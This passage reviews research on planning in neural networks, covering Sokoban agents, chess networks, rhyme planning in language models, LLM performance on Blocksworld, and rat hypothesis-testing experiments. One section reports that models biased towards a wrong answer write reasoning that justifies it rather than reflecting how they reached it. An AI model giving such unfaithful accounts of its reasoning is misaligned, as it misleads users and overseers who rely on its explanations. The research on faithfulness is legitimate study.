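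To find out which, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside another network of this design. They count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions, which are close to the definition of planning given earlier:

1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
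3. The plans influence what it does.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan as a map. They trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each probe had five possible outputs, the four directions and "never". It received only the 32 numbers that one layer keeps for the square, so it had 160 weights, too few to compute a route. These probes did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board. Adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares helped very little, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

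The researchers also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as "left in one step, up in two". Probes for such a list had 64 times as many weights as the other probes, but did only slightly better than the same probes trained on the picture. The network seems to store its plan as directions on the squares of the board, without recording when each move will happen.

If the network plans, its arrows should become more accurate as it computes. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, and decoded the arrows after each tick. The arrows predicted the agent's later behaviour with increasing accuracy. The network's ability to benefit from extra computation also developed alongside the plan during training. Across the first 50 million training steps, versions of the network whose arrows were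 easier to decode gained more from waiting.

Levels with a corridor gave the best evidence that the network evaluates its plans. The agent started next to a box that it could push onto the target at the entrance, which would seal the corridor. It solved at least half the levels without waiting when the corridor had 2 squares, but needed to wait two steps when it had 10 and three steps when it had 14. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the agent at first plans the push that would seal the corridor. Before the agent moves, its decoded path grows backwards from a second box at the far end until it reaches the entrance, and the plan changes to pushing the first box out of the way.

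Other examples support the same conclusion. The network sometimes planned to send two boxes to one target and then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the arrows changed to show a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels. These are selected examples, and Bush and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

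### Sending the agent the long way round

The third condition requires an intervention. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with patterns of similar size from untrained probes.

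| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random pattern | Box pushes, trained probe | Box pushes, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and some did much better than others. Almost any strong disturbance may put the agent off the short route, so the first-layer result for box pushes is not very impressive, but the third-layer results are. The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, and in their examples the network filled in the remaining arrows. This would be expected if the change had altered a plan, but odd if it had merely triggered a single turn.

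These levels were simple and designed to have two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on their own network, using 24,000 moments from difficult standard levels. They tried to make a box or the agent leave a square in a particular direction. This worked for 49.3% of box pushes but only 7.1% of the agent's steps. Many of the box failures occurred because the network tended not to make pushes that would leave a box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figures rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

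The low figures for the agent do not necessarily contradict Bush and colleagues' findings, because the harsher test did not exclude moments when the agent was pushing a box. At those moments, the plan for the box determines where the agent goes. The evidence that box plans control behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence about the agent's own path.

### How the arrows join up

The arrows usually grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, until they meet. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method in which a program works from both ends of a problem, except that the network extends several routes at once.

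Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the mechanism behind this. Together, the network's three layers keep 96 numbers per square, and 59 of these represent parts of routes. One is high wherever a box will later move right, so a researcher can read the plan without a probe. When the team erased what these 59 numbers had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

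The network extends a route through learned weights that connect neighbouring squares. If "push right" is active on one square, the weights activate it on the next square to the right, and other weights do the same in reverse. In an idealised row of six squares, with a box on the first and a target on the last, the route would grow like this:

| Round | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 (target) |
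|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | → | | | | → | |
| 2 | → | → | | → | → | |
| 3 | → | → | → | → | → | |

Working from one end would take five rounds. The weights that let a route turn a corner are weaker, so the network prefers to keep going straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, leaving room for an alternative. If two routes need the same box to go in different directions, the stronger direction suppresses the weaker one. The researchers confirmed this in a level with two equally good routes, where both routes stayed active when the connections responsible were cut.

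These weights form part of a world model because they encode where a push will move a box. The theorem about general agents does not predict this, because it concerns agents that succeed at many different goals and this network has only one. The weights also resemble associations because each links one push to the next, but together they assemble routes the agent has never taken. Turchin thought combining steps this way required control over association, which an animal's learning could not provide. In this network, a reward rule with no lookahead produced both the links and the process that chains them.

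Researchers still disagree about whether this is a search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network does not generate several plans, compare their values and choose the best. They had not found a stored value for each plan, and the amount of waiting a level required did not depend on how many positions a standard search program had to examine.

The 2025 work fills part of this gap by showing that rival routes compete inside the network. However, they do not compete on how much reward each would bring. Every step reduces the reward, but the activity along a route does not depend on its length. Short routes tend to win because they connect sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The network therefore evaluates routes crudely, dropping those that are blocked or in conflict and favouring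 the one that connects first. But whether a route is blocked is a predicted consequence of following it, so the network does seem to plan in the sense defined earlier.

These networks also plan less thoroughly than a conventional search. A larger version of Guez and colleagues' network solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in 10 hours. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network's output stage so that it could play on bigger boards, then tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every corridor up to 15 squares across but failed at 16, no matter how much time it was given. They later found that multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 let the network solve a level 40 squares across, which suggests that long routes had been fading before they could join up.

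Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of weights in four other networks that they had trained independently, so the main findings do not depend on a single network. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a network that plays a version of Pac-Man, and in one of a more ordinary design, which has no memory from one step to the next and improves its plan from layer to layer. But the original design suits Sokoban unusually well, because it keeps separate numbers for every square and the game has obvious starting points at both ends of a plan. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment without these advantages.

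### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is harder to study, because a move can affect distant squares and the opponent replies. Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with an explicit search. The network assigns a probability to each move in a single pass, and the search uses these probabilities to decide which continuations to explore. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search. They chose tactical puzzles with a single best line of play, in which the first move is hard to judge without considering the later ones.

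The researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of the network's activity with activity from a different position and measures the effect on its output. Changing the activity at most squares made little difference to the probability of the correct first move. Changing it at the squares to which pieces would move later in the best line had an unusually large effect. Cutting a single attention link that carried information between the relevant squares also did disproportionate damage.

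Jenner and colleagues concluded that look-ahead is important in many tactically complex positions. They did not test whether the network compares different lines, and they could not describe its algorithm. Their choice of puzzles also makes the result a poor guide to how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, where simpler rules of thumb may be enough.

Cruz (2025) extends this finding in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reporting that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one sequence of moves. This is partial evidence of the missing comparison, since a network could consider two sequences without choosing between them by their results. Cruz also found that how far the network looks ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

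A network may find a move by looking ahead and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network finds but "forgets" before its output. The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles to see whether look-ahead fails or works but is overridden. They argue that it works, but that preferences learned in training override it. If so, a wrong move is weak evidence that a network did not look ahead, much as a rat that presses a lever out of habit may still know what the lever delivers.

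### Skill copied from a planner

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) showed how strong a network can be at chess without any explicit search during play. They used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that searches through future moves, to evaluate the positions and legal moves in 10 million games, which gave them 15 billion training examples. They trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's judgements. The resulting player reached 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, a rating the researchers describe as grandmaster level.

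Training such a network uses the results of many Stockfish searches, but the trained network answers almost at once. It cannot have memorised the answers, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that no one has played before. It was still an imperfect copy of Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues say that perfect distillation remains out of reach. We should expect some gap, because a search engine can spend longer on a difficult position and a single pass of a transformer cannot.

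*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a similar network whose designers aimed for playing strength rather than to copy a search engine. As an example of what they call long-term planning, they give a position in which the network finds a long king march that the grandmaster Nigel Short once played. The move is impressive, but it doesn't show how the network chose it. The network might have worked out the whole march, or learned that the king belongs further up the board in positions of this kind.

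In 2019, Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that learns from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They preferred to judge by behaviour, and by that standard a good enough copy is a planner. But that standard does not help predict how an imperfect copy will behave, because a network that recognises familiar patterns and one that works out consequences are likely to fail in different positions.

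If planning is defined by mechanism, the way a network was trained does not settle whether it plans. Ruoss and colleagues' network was trained on Stockfish's evaluations of moves, but not on the sequences of moves that Stockfish searched to produce them. The network may have learned only to recognise similar positions, or it may have learned to work out good moves by looking ahead. Its playing strength is compatible with both.

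Leela's network suggests that a network trained by copying a planner can still learn to look ahead. It was trained on games that the program played against itself, to predict the moves that the program's own search preferred. This training also involved a good deal of distillation, yet the network seems to have acquired some look-ahead of its own. Jenner and colleagues' interventions could test whether the same is true of a network trained on Stockfish's judgements. For now, the best evidence that a trained network plans comes from Sokoban, where the network had no planner to copy.

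## Planning in language models

A language model writes one word at a time, and the first stage of its training penalises it only for giving too little probability to the next word. A model might therefore seem to need only words that fit the preceding text, without working out in advance how the sentence will end.

But the best next word often depends on a later one. Suppose that in the training text, "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant" 70% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 20% and "an auditor" 10%. The best prediction for the next word is then "an" with a probability of 80%. A model that gives "an" only 5%, because "a" is much more common in English, receives a penalty of about 3.0 each time "an" follows, compared with about 0.2 for the best prediction. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*,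 put this generally. The ideal probability of the next word x is a sum over every possible continuation s:

P(x | text so far) = Σ P(x | s) × P(s | text so far)

A perfect predictor therefore behaves as if it had considered every way the text might continue. Yan and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Blondel and colleagues that learning to predict the next word is equivalent to learning to model whole sequences.

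This specifies what the predictions should be, but not how a network arrives at them. A model could link "financial records" directly to "an" without representing an accountant. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) mentions another reason why the pressure to plan may be weak. During this stage of training, the model always continues the original text. If it wrongly predicts "a", the training program still supplies "an", and the model can predict "accountant" from there, so it never has to finish the sentence it would have started. Training by reward on text the model wrote itself does make it continue from its own words, so it may favour planning more strongly.

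### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line had to both rhyme and make sense. The researchers expected the model to improvise until the last word and only then find a rhyme.

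Researchers used a second network to break a language model's activity down into features, each of which tends to be active for one concept, such as rabbits or a particular rhyme sound. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended with other rhymes much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The earlier words changed too, since "habit" doesn't follow naturally from "like a starving". When they added features for "green", the line ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme with the first line. In the carrot couplet, these changes worked only when made at the line break. The researchers then added the "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word in 70%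 of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is good evidence that the model can hold a goal and write towards it, but weaker evidence of planning in the full sense, which includes evaluating possible sequences by their consequences. Two candidate words were active at once, but the experiment does not show that the model compared the lines they would lead to. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

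### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the rhyme experiment into a definition that researchers can test on open models. On their account, a language model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to output that word or concept later, and not merely as the very next word.
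2. *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to output earlier words that prepare for it.

When a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", it may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would satisfy the first condition. It would satisfy the second only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

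Earlier researchers often claimed that a model was planning if a probe could predict a later word from the model's activity. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although writing this sequence requires no planning.

They demonstrated the problem by giving models the first sentence of a story and asking for another sentence that introduced a new animal. Probes reading the model's activity at the end of the request could often predict which of the four most common animals it would choose. In Llama-3 with 8 billion weights, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a request that had produced a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, and usually its choice did not change.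 The information the probes had found therefore mostly did not determine the animal, and the model could still compute its choice from the rest of the text.

For a test of actual planning, they chose the smallest case they could find, which was the choice between "a" and "an". They wrote descriptions of 458 professions and objects, of which 105 required "an", and gave them to five models from the Qwen-3 family. All five models chose "a" correctly over 80% of the time, but they differed greatly on "an":

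| Model size | When the right word was "an" |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights | always chose "a" |
| 4 and 8 billion | improved steadily with size |
| 14 billion | correct in over 80% of cases |

When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the smaller models usually produced the intended noun, so they had not failed simply because they couldn't think of it. This is clearer in a second task, where a model has to write "there is 1 dog" after a sentence in which five dogs become one. The smallest models wrote "there are 1 dog", which shows that they could calculate the number but did not use it to choose the verb before it.

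In the 14-billion-weight model, Hanna and Ameisen traced how the noun affects the article. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they activated other features that favoured "an". Switching off such planning features made the model less likely to write "an" correctly. Where models had failed, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not. Neither change made much difference when the right word was "a", probably because the model writes "a" by default.

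The "accountant" features work largely through the intermediate step, rather than simply by resembling the output pattern for "an". When the researchers changed them again while holding all the other features fixed, the effect became much weaker. Boosting the features also helped the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which seem to have the same mechanism but often fail to activate it. In Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la", the researchers found few planning features, and changing them had little effect.

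The article task meets both conditions, but the plan extends only one word ahead. Couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines and had five Qwen models write the second. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line without much planning. Near the end of that line, features signalling that it was about to end caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

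The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those of another couplet. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which satisfies the first condition. To test the second, the researchers removed the last word from both the new lines and the original ones, then had the models complete them while still steering them towards the new rhyme. The models produced the new rhyme equally often for both sets of lines, so the altered lines did not lead up to it any better than the originals did.

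The larger models sometimes planned a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" could become active early enough for the model to write "in the night". Such features occurred in only a small minority of couplets, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several words ahead is rare even in models with 14 billion weights.

### Where a model keeps its rhyme

Maar and colleagues report implicit planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion weights, though it was weaker in the smaller ones. They averaged each model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to its activity at the end of a new first line. In a couplet about a bird's wing, one model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers pushed it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed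 in a golden light".

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies tested the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word, then had the model complete what was left. In every model, the intended rhyme came up more often than chance. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still had access to the first line, which may have hidden a modest effect of the words in between. But a plan for only the last few words could be enough to beat chance, since "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely whatever the rest of the line contains. That would fit the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found.

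Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model stores the coming rhyme. They used probes on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and found that the rhyme became easier to read at the line break as the models grew. They then replaced the activity at one position with activity from a couplet that needed a different rhyme, and counted how often the model changed its rhyme to match:

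| Model | Changed at the last word of the first line | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model, Gemma-3-27B, used the information at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five of its attention heads, which copy information from one position to another. The other models carried the same information at the line break but didn't use it there, and instead took it from the rhyming word itself when they needed it. Hanna and Ameisen had warned that information can be decoded from a model that doesn't use it. The experiment used only five pairs of couplets. It also measured only the final rhyme, so it can't show whether Gemma-3-27B wrote the rest of the line to suit that rhyme.

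Yan and colleagues examined how a model's plans change as it writes. They suggest that prompts written by people are slightly unfamiliar to a model, so it starts with a plan based on its general expectations. The plan settles as the model's own text accumulates and the context becomes more familiar. In one experiment, two models with 7 and 8 billion weights wrote 60 guesses of people's heights in a row. The models' activity predicted the next few numbers much better than distant ones, but its predictions of the number eight positions ahead became much better later in the sequence.

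This does not yet meet Hanna and Ameisen's standard for evidence of planning, because Yan and colleagues did not change the activity to see whether the numbers changed. The models always chose their most probable next word, so they could also have settled into a repeating pattern, like the model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6.

The other experiment tested the mistaken first steps more directly. The models saw 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and had to continue the series. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When it continued 64 numbers it had written itself, its first number averaged 9.4. For the other six means, Llama's first number moved clearly closer to the true mean for 50 and 0 but further away for 30 and −30, with no statistically significant difference for −10 and −50. None of Qwen's seven differences was significant. The effect is therefore not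 very consistent, and a biased first guess need not come from a plan.

### Stacking blocks under false names

These plans all stay inside the network, but a language model can also write out a plan. The written text becomes part of its input, which lets it do more computation than a single pass allows. The best-known tests of written plans use Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another or unstack it. It can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. If C is on A and the goal is to have A on B, the shortest plan is to unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack it on B.

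Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues included such tasks in PlanBench, a set of planning tests from 2023. Because the internet contains many discussions of stacking blocks, a model might produce a plausible plan from memory. The test therefore has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the names. *AlgoPilot* (2026) describes actions with names such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome", and the model has to work out from the rules what each one does. According to *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), this tests whether a model recovers the underlying structure without help from familiar words. The new names do not affect a conventional planning program, because it does not use the meanings of words.

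Early language models did badly on the ordinary tasks and worse on the disguised ones. In a 2024 position paper, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, with Valmeekam and others, argued that language models can't plan. One reason they gave was that a model spends the same amount of time on every word, however hard the problem, so it cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. They proposed using language models to suggest plans and a separate program to check them.

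The argument about time holds for a single word, but a model that writes a thousand intermediate words before answering spends a thousand times as long. The argument also doesn't rule out small plans within a single pass. Maar and colleagues reply that people's planning is also limited, yet people plan ahead when they speak.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, have since changed the results. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps, while some of the new ones have hundreds of blocks. A program checked every plan. Corrêa and colleagues later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, and compared the language models with Scorpion Maidu,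 a conventional planner that won a section of the 2023 competition:

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The unqualified claim that language models cannot produce valid plans is therefore out of date. Some recent papers still repeat it, relying on older studies. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), for example, cites work from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that models reliably fail on problems with more than a few blocks, even when they write out their reasoning.

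Disguising the names in a planning task still lowers performance, but much less for the best models. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld without otherwise changing the tasks. The model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. It never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible. This suggests that it had trouble keeping track of what the strange terms meant, which isn't quite the same as being unable to plan. When Corrêa and colleagues disguised the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer tasks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that a smaller Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 97% on four sets of PlanBench tasks, two of them disguised. GPT-5.4 did much worse unless it worked through a pipeline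 based on a formal planning language.

Contamination from training data is a reasonable worry even with new tasks, because the domains are old. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that in four of the eight domains, including Sokoban, it often recognised the domain from its structure despite the disguised names. In the other four it never recognised the domain, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks than with ordinary names, so memory of familiar puzzles can't explain most of its success.

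Some models also produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. But a long plan doesn't always require much foresight. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This takes at most four actions per block, or about 1,900 for 477 blocks, and needs almost no search. Corrêa and colleagues accepted valid plans of any length, and they say conventional planners remain far better at finding the shortest one. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Search can't be Gemini's only weakness, however, because it solved just 36 of 45 tasks in a lift-scheduling domain where the conventional planners solved them all.

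The language models also need far more computing resources. The conventional planners used one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. This difference matters for practical uses such as scheduling lorries, but it doesn't bear on whether the model plans.

### Whether the written reasoning produces the plan

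A model's reasoning text could be how it reaches its answer, or it could be an explanation of an answer it had already reached. Miles Turpin and colleagues found clear cases of the second in 2023. When they biased models towards a wrong answer, the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in newer reasoning models.

A faked calculation can be evidence of latent planning. A reader of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the rhyme research, compared it to writing a couplet. Claude chooses the last word of the couplet and then finds a sentence that leads to it, just as it chooses the final number of a faked calculation and then finds steps that lead there. The written steps in the calculation therefore follow from the answer and shouldn't be read as its cause.

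This is possible only if the model can settle on an answer before it writes. It can easily do that for a multiple-choice question or a number that somebody has suggested, but hardly for a plan of several hundred steps in a new task. Kambhampati's argument about constant time supports this, because if a single pass cannot work out a large plan, the intermediate text must contribute. The length of the text is also consistent with the idea that it contributes. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more when Corrêa and colleagues disguised the names. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 words or word pieces to solve Mystery Blocksworld, far more than for the ordinary version.

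The link between harder tasks and longer text is only a correlation, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in more than the length of its reasoning. A stronger test would change one written step, such as the position of a block, and check whether the later steps follow the change, as the Sokoban agent followed its altered arrows. Even if they did, the model might do some of its planning without writing it down. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning of that kind in models of up to 14 billion weights, but the tools for tracing it in larger open models are mostly not yet available.

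## Forming and testing hypotheses

A planner has to know what its actions do, and in a new environment it must find this out. One way is to form a conjecture, test it, and give it up if it fails. Psychologists have argued about whether rats do this since 1932, when Krechevsky's *On the Pre-Solution Period in Learning* re-examined records of rats learning to choose alleys by whether they contained a hurdle. A typical rat scores at chance for dozens of trials and then improves quickly. Most psychologists took the early choices to be random, but Krechevsky thought the rat was trying out solutions and dropping them when they failed.

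Krechevsky looked for patterns in rats' choices that had nothing to do with the right answer, such as always turning left or alternating between left and right. According to *Position Preference and Discrimination Learning* (Goer, 1954), Krechevsky counted a pattern as real only if it was at least three standard deviations from chance. Over 40 two-way choices, this means turning the same way at least 30 times. Most of the rats met this standard with some pattern before they solved the problem. Krechevsky called the patterns "hypotheses", though he said the word only described what the rats did.

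In a later experiment, Krechevsky (1933) ran rats for 14 days in an apparatus where no habit was correct, so any pattern in their choices had to come from the rats. But the rats could have been acting on a conjecture or a preference for one side, and we can't tell which from the pattern alone.

### The same runs without hypotheses

In 1936 Kenneth Spence showed that gradually changing strengths could produce such runs. Suppose a rat gets food for choosing a door marked with a circle rather than one marked with a triangle, and the two figures swap sides unpredictably. Spence gave each side and each figure its own strength. The rat chooses the door whose side and figure have the higher total strength. Food increases the strengths of the chosen side and figure, while failure reduces them, and larger strengths lose more than smaller ones.

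In a simplified version, food adds 1 to each strength involved, and failure takes away 5% of it. The rat starts out preferring the left, so left has a strength of 90, right 75, and each figure 10.

| Trial | Circle is on the | Pull of left door | Pull of right door | Choice | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 100 | 85 | left | yes |
| 2 | right | 101 | 86 | left | no |
| 3 | right | 96 | 86 | left | no |
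| 4 | left | 93 | 84 | left | yes |
| 5 | right | 92 | 87 | left | no |
| 6 | left | 91 | 84 | left | yes |
| 7 | left | 93 | 84 | left | yes |
| 8 | right | 90 | 89 | left | no |
| 9 | left | 91 | 83 | left | yes |
| 10 | right | 86 | 90 | right | yes |
| 11 | right | 86 | 92 | right | yes |
| 12 | left | 95 | 85 | left | yes |

The simulated rat goes left nine times in a row and then never makes another mistake. The circle's strength rises from the first trial onward, from 10 to 15 by the end of the ninth, while the triangle's falls to about 8. The rat's behaviour changes suddenly only because its choice depends on which total is larger. An observer might wrongly conclude that it gave up "always go left" and suddenly saw that the circle mattered.

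The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had taken sudden solutions as evidence that learning involves more than association. Spence (1938) replied in *Gradual Versus Sudden Solutions to Discrimination Problems* that calling them "insight" merely restates the problem. He admitted that association theorists had no satisfactory account of sudden solutions either, but saw no reason why they could not develop one.

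Spence's theory had weaknesses too. Goer pointed out that its constants were arbitrary. He also noted that the rat gets food on about half of its trips to the preferred side, and that habits rewarded only some of the time are very hard to extinguish. Under the wider theory that Spence accepted, the preference for one side should therefore last much longer than he supposed.

### Swapping the cues before the rat has solved the problem

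The two accounts differ on what a rat learns during a run of left turns. On Krechevsky's account, a rat that is testing "left" learns nothing about the figures, so an experimenter could make the triangle correct after the ninth trial without slowing the rat down. On Spence's account, the circle is by then 7 points ahead of the triangle, and the rat has to undo this lead first.

Goer reviews the experiments designed to decide between them. In each, the experimenters compared rats that had some early training with the cues reversed to rats that had not.

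| Experiment | Cues | Early trials | Later learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krechevsky | horizontal or vertical rows of squares | 20 | faster |
| Krechevsky | the same | 40 | slower |
| Ehrenfreund, platform at normal height | upright or inverted triangle | 40 | no difference |
| Ehrenfreund, platform raised | the same | 40 | slower |
| Bollinger, as analysed by Spence | black or white alley | 20 | slower |

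Krechevsky thought the result after 20 trials supported his theory. He explained the result after 40 by saying those rats had already begun to respond to the rows. Spence replied that the rats with 20 trials had not yet been looking at the right part of the cards, so they could not have learned anything about them. Ehrenfreund's experiment supports Spence. In it, rats jumped from a platform towards the cards, and early training affected later learning only when the platform was high enough for them to face the centre of the card.

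By 1954 most researchers had accepted Spence's view that learning is continuous, although a few experiments still supported the opposing view. The evidence refutes the strong claim that a rat learns only about the hypothesis it is testing. However, Spence defended his view by assuming that a rat learns only about what it looks at. If a rat systematically changes what it looks at, its learning still has some of the selectivity that interested Krechevsky, now described as attention.

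How quickly a learner adjusts to change may be a better clue to whether it is testing hypotheses than a sudden solution is. In *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, Gallistel contrasts two kinds of learner. One finds a good policy by trial and error, so it must adjust slowly when the environment changes abruptly. The other acts on information about the state of the world, so its behaviour can change as abruptly as the world does. Spence's rat can switch its behaviour suddenly, but how long it takes to reach that point depends on how strong the old habit has become.

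### Reading a hypothesis from unrewarded choices

In 1966 the psychologist Marvin Levine found a way to identify a person's current hypothesis without asking for it. He showed students pairs of letters that differed in shape, colour, size and side, and told them that one of these features determined the right answer. This left eight simple hypotheses, such as "black" or "the one on the left". After each trial with feedback came four blank trials, on which the experimenter said nothing. The blank trials could look like this:

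| Blank trial | Left | Right | Choice under "black" | Choice under "large" | Choice under "X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large black X | small white T | left | left | left |
| 2 | large white T | small black X | right | left | right |
| 3 | small black T | large white X | left | right | right |
| 4 | small white X | large black T | right | right | left |

Each of the eight hypotheses gives a different series of four choices. There are 16 possible series, so someone who guessed would match one of the hypotheses half the time. Levine's students did so more than 90% of the time.

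The method also shows what happens to a hypothesis after feedback. Levine decided in advance when to say "right" and "wrong", whatever the student chose. Students kept their hypothesis about 95% of the time after "right" and only about 2% of the time after "wrong". Earlier mathematical models had assumed that after an error, a person picks at random from the full set of hypotheses, including the one that has just failed. Under that assumption, students would have picked the failed hypothesis again one time in eight. *Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks* (Kenoyer, 1970) reports that Levine's study led researchers to reject this assumption.

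This is much stronger evidence than Krechevsky's runs. Spence's simulated rat would also give consistent answers on blank trials, because one strength dominates its choices. But it went left on the trial after each of its first three failures, whereas Levine's students dropped a hypothesis after a single failure. The students' behaviour meets the earlier definition of hypothesising, although knowing what kinds of rule to expect helped them.

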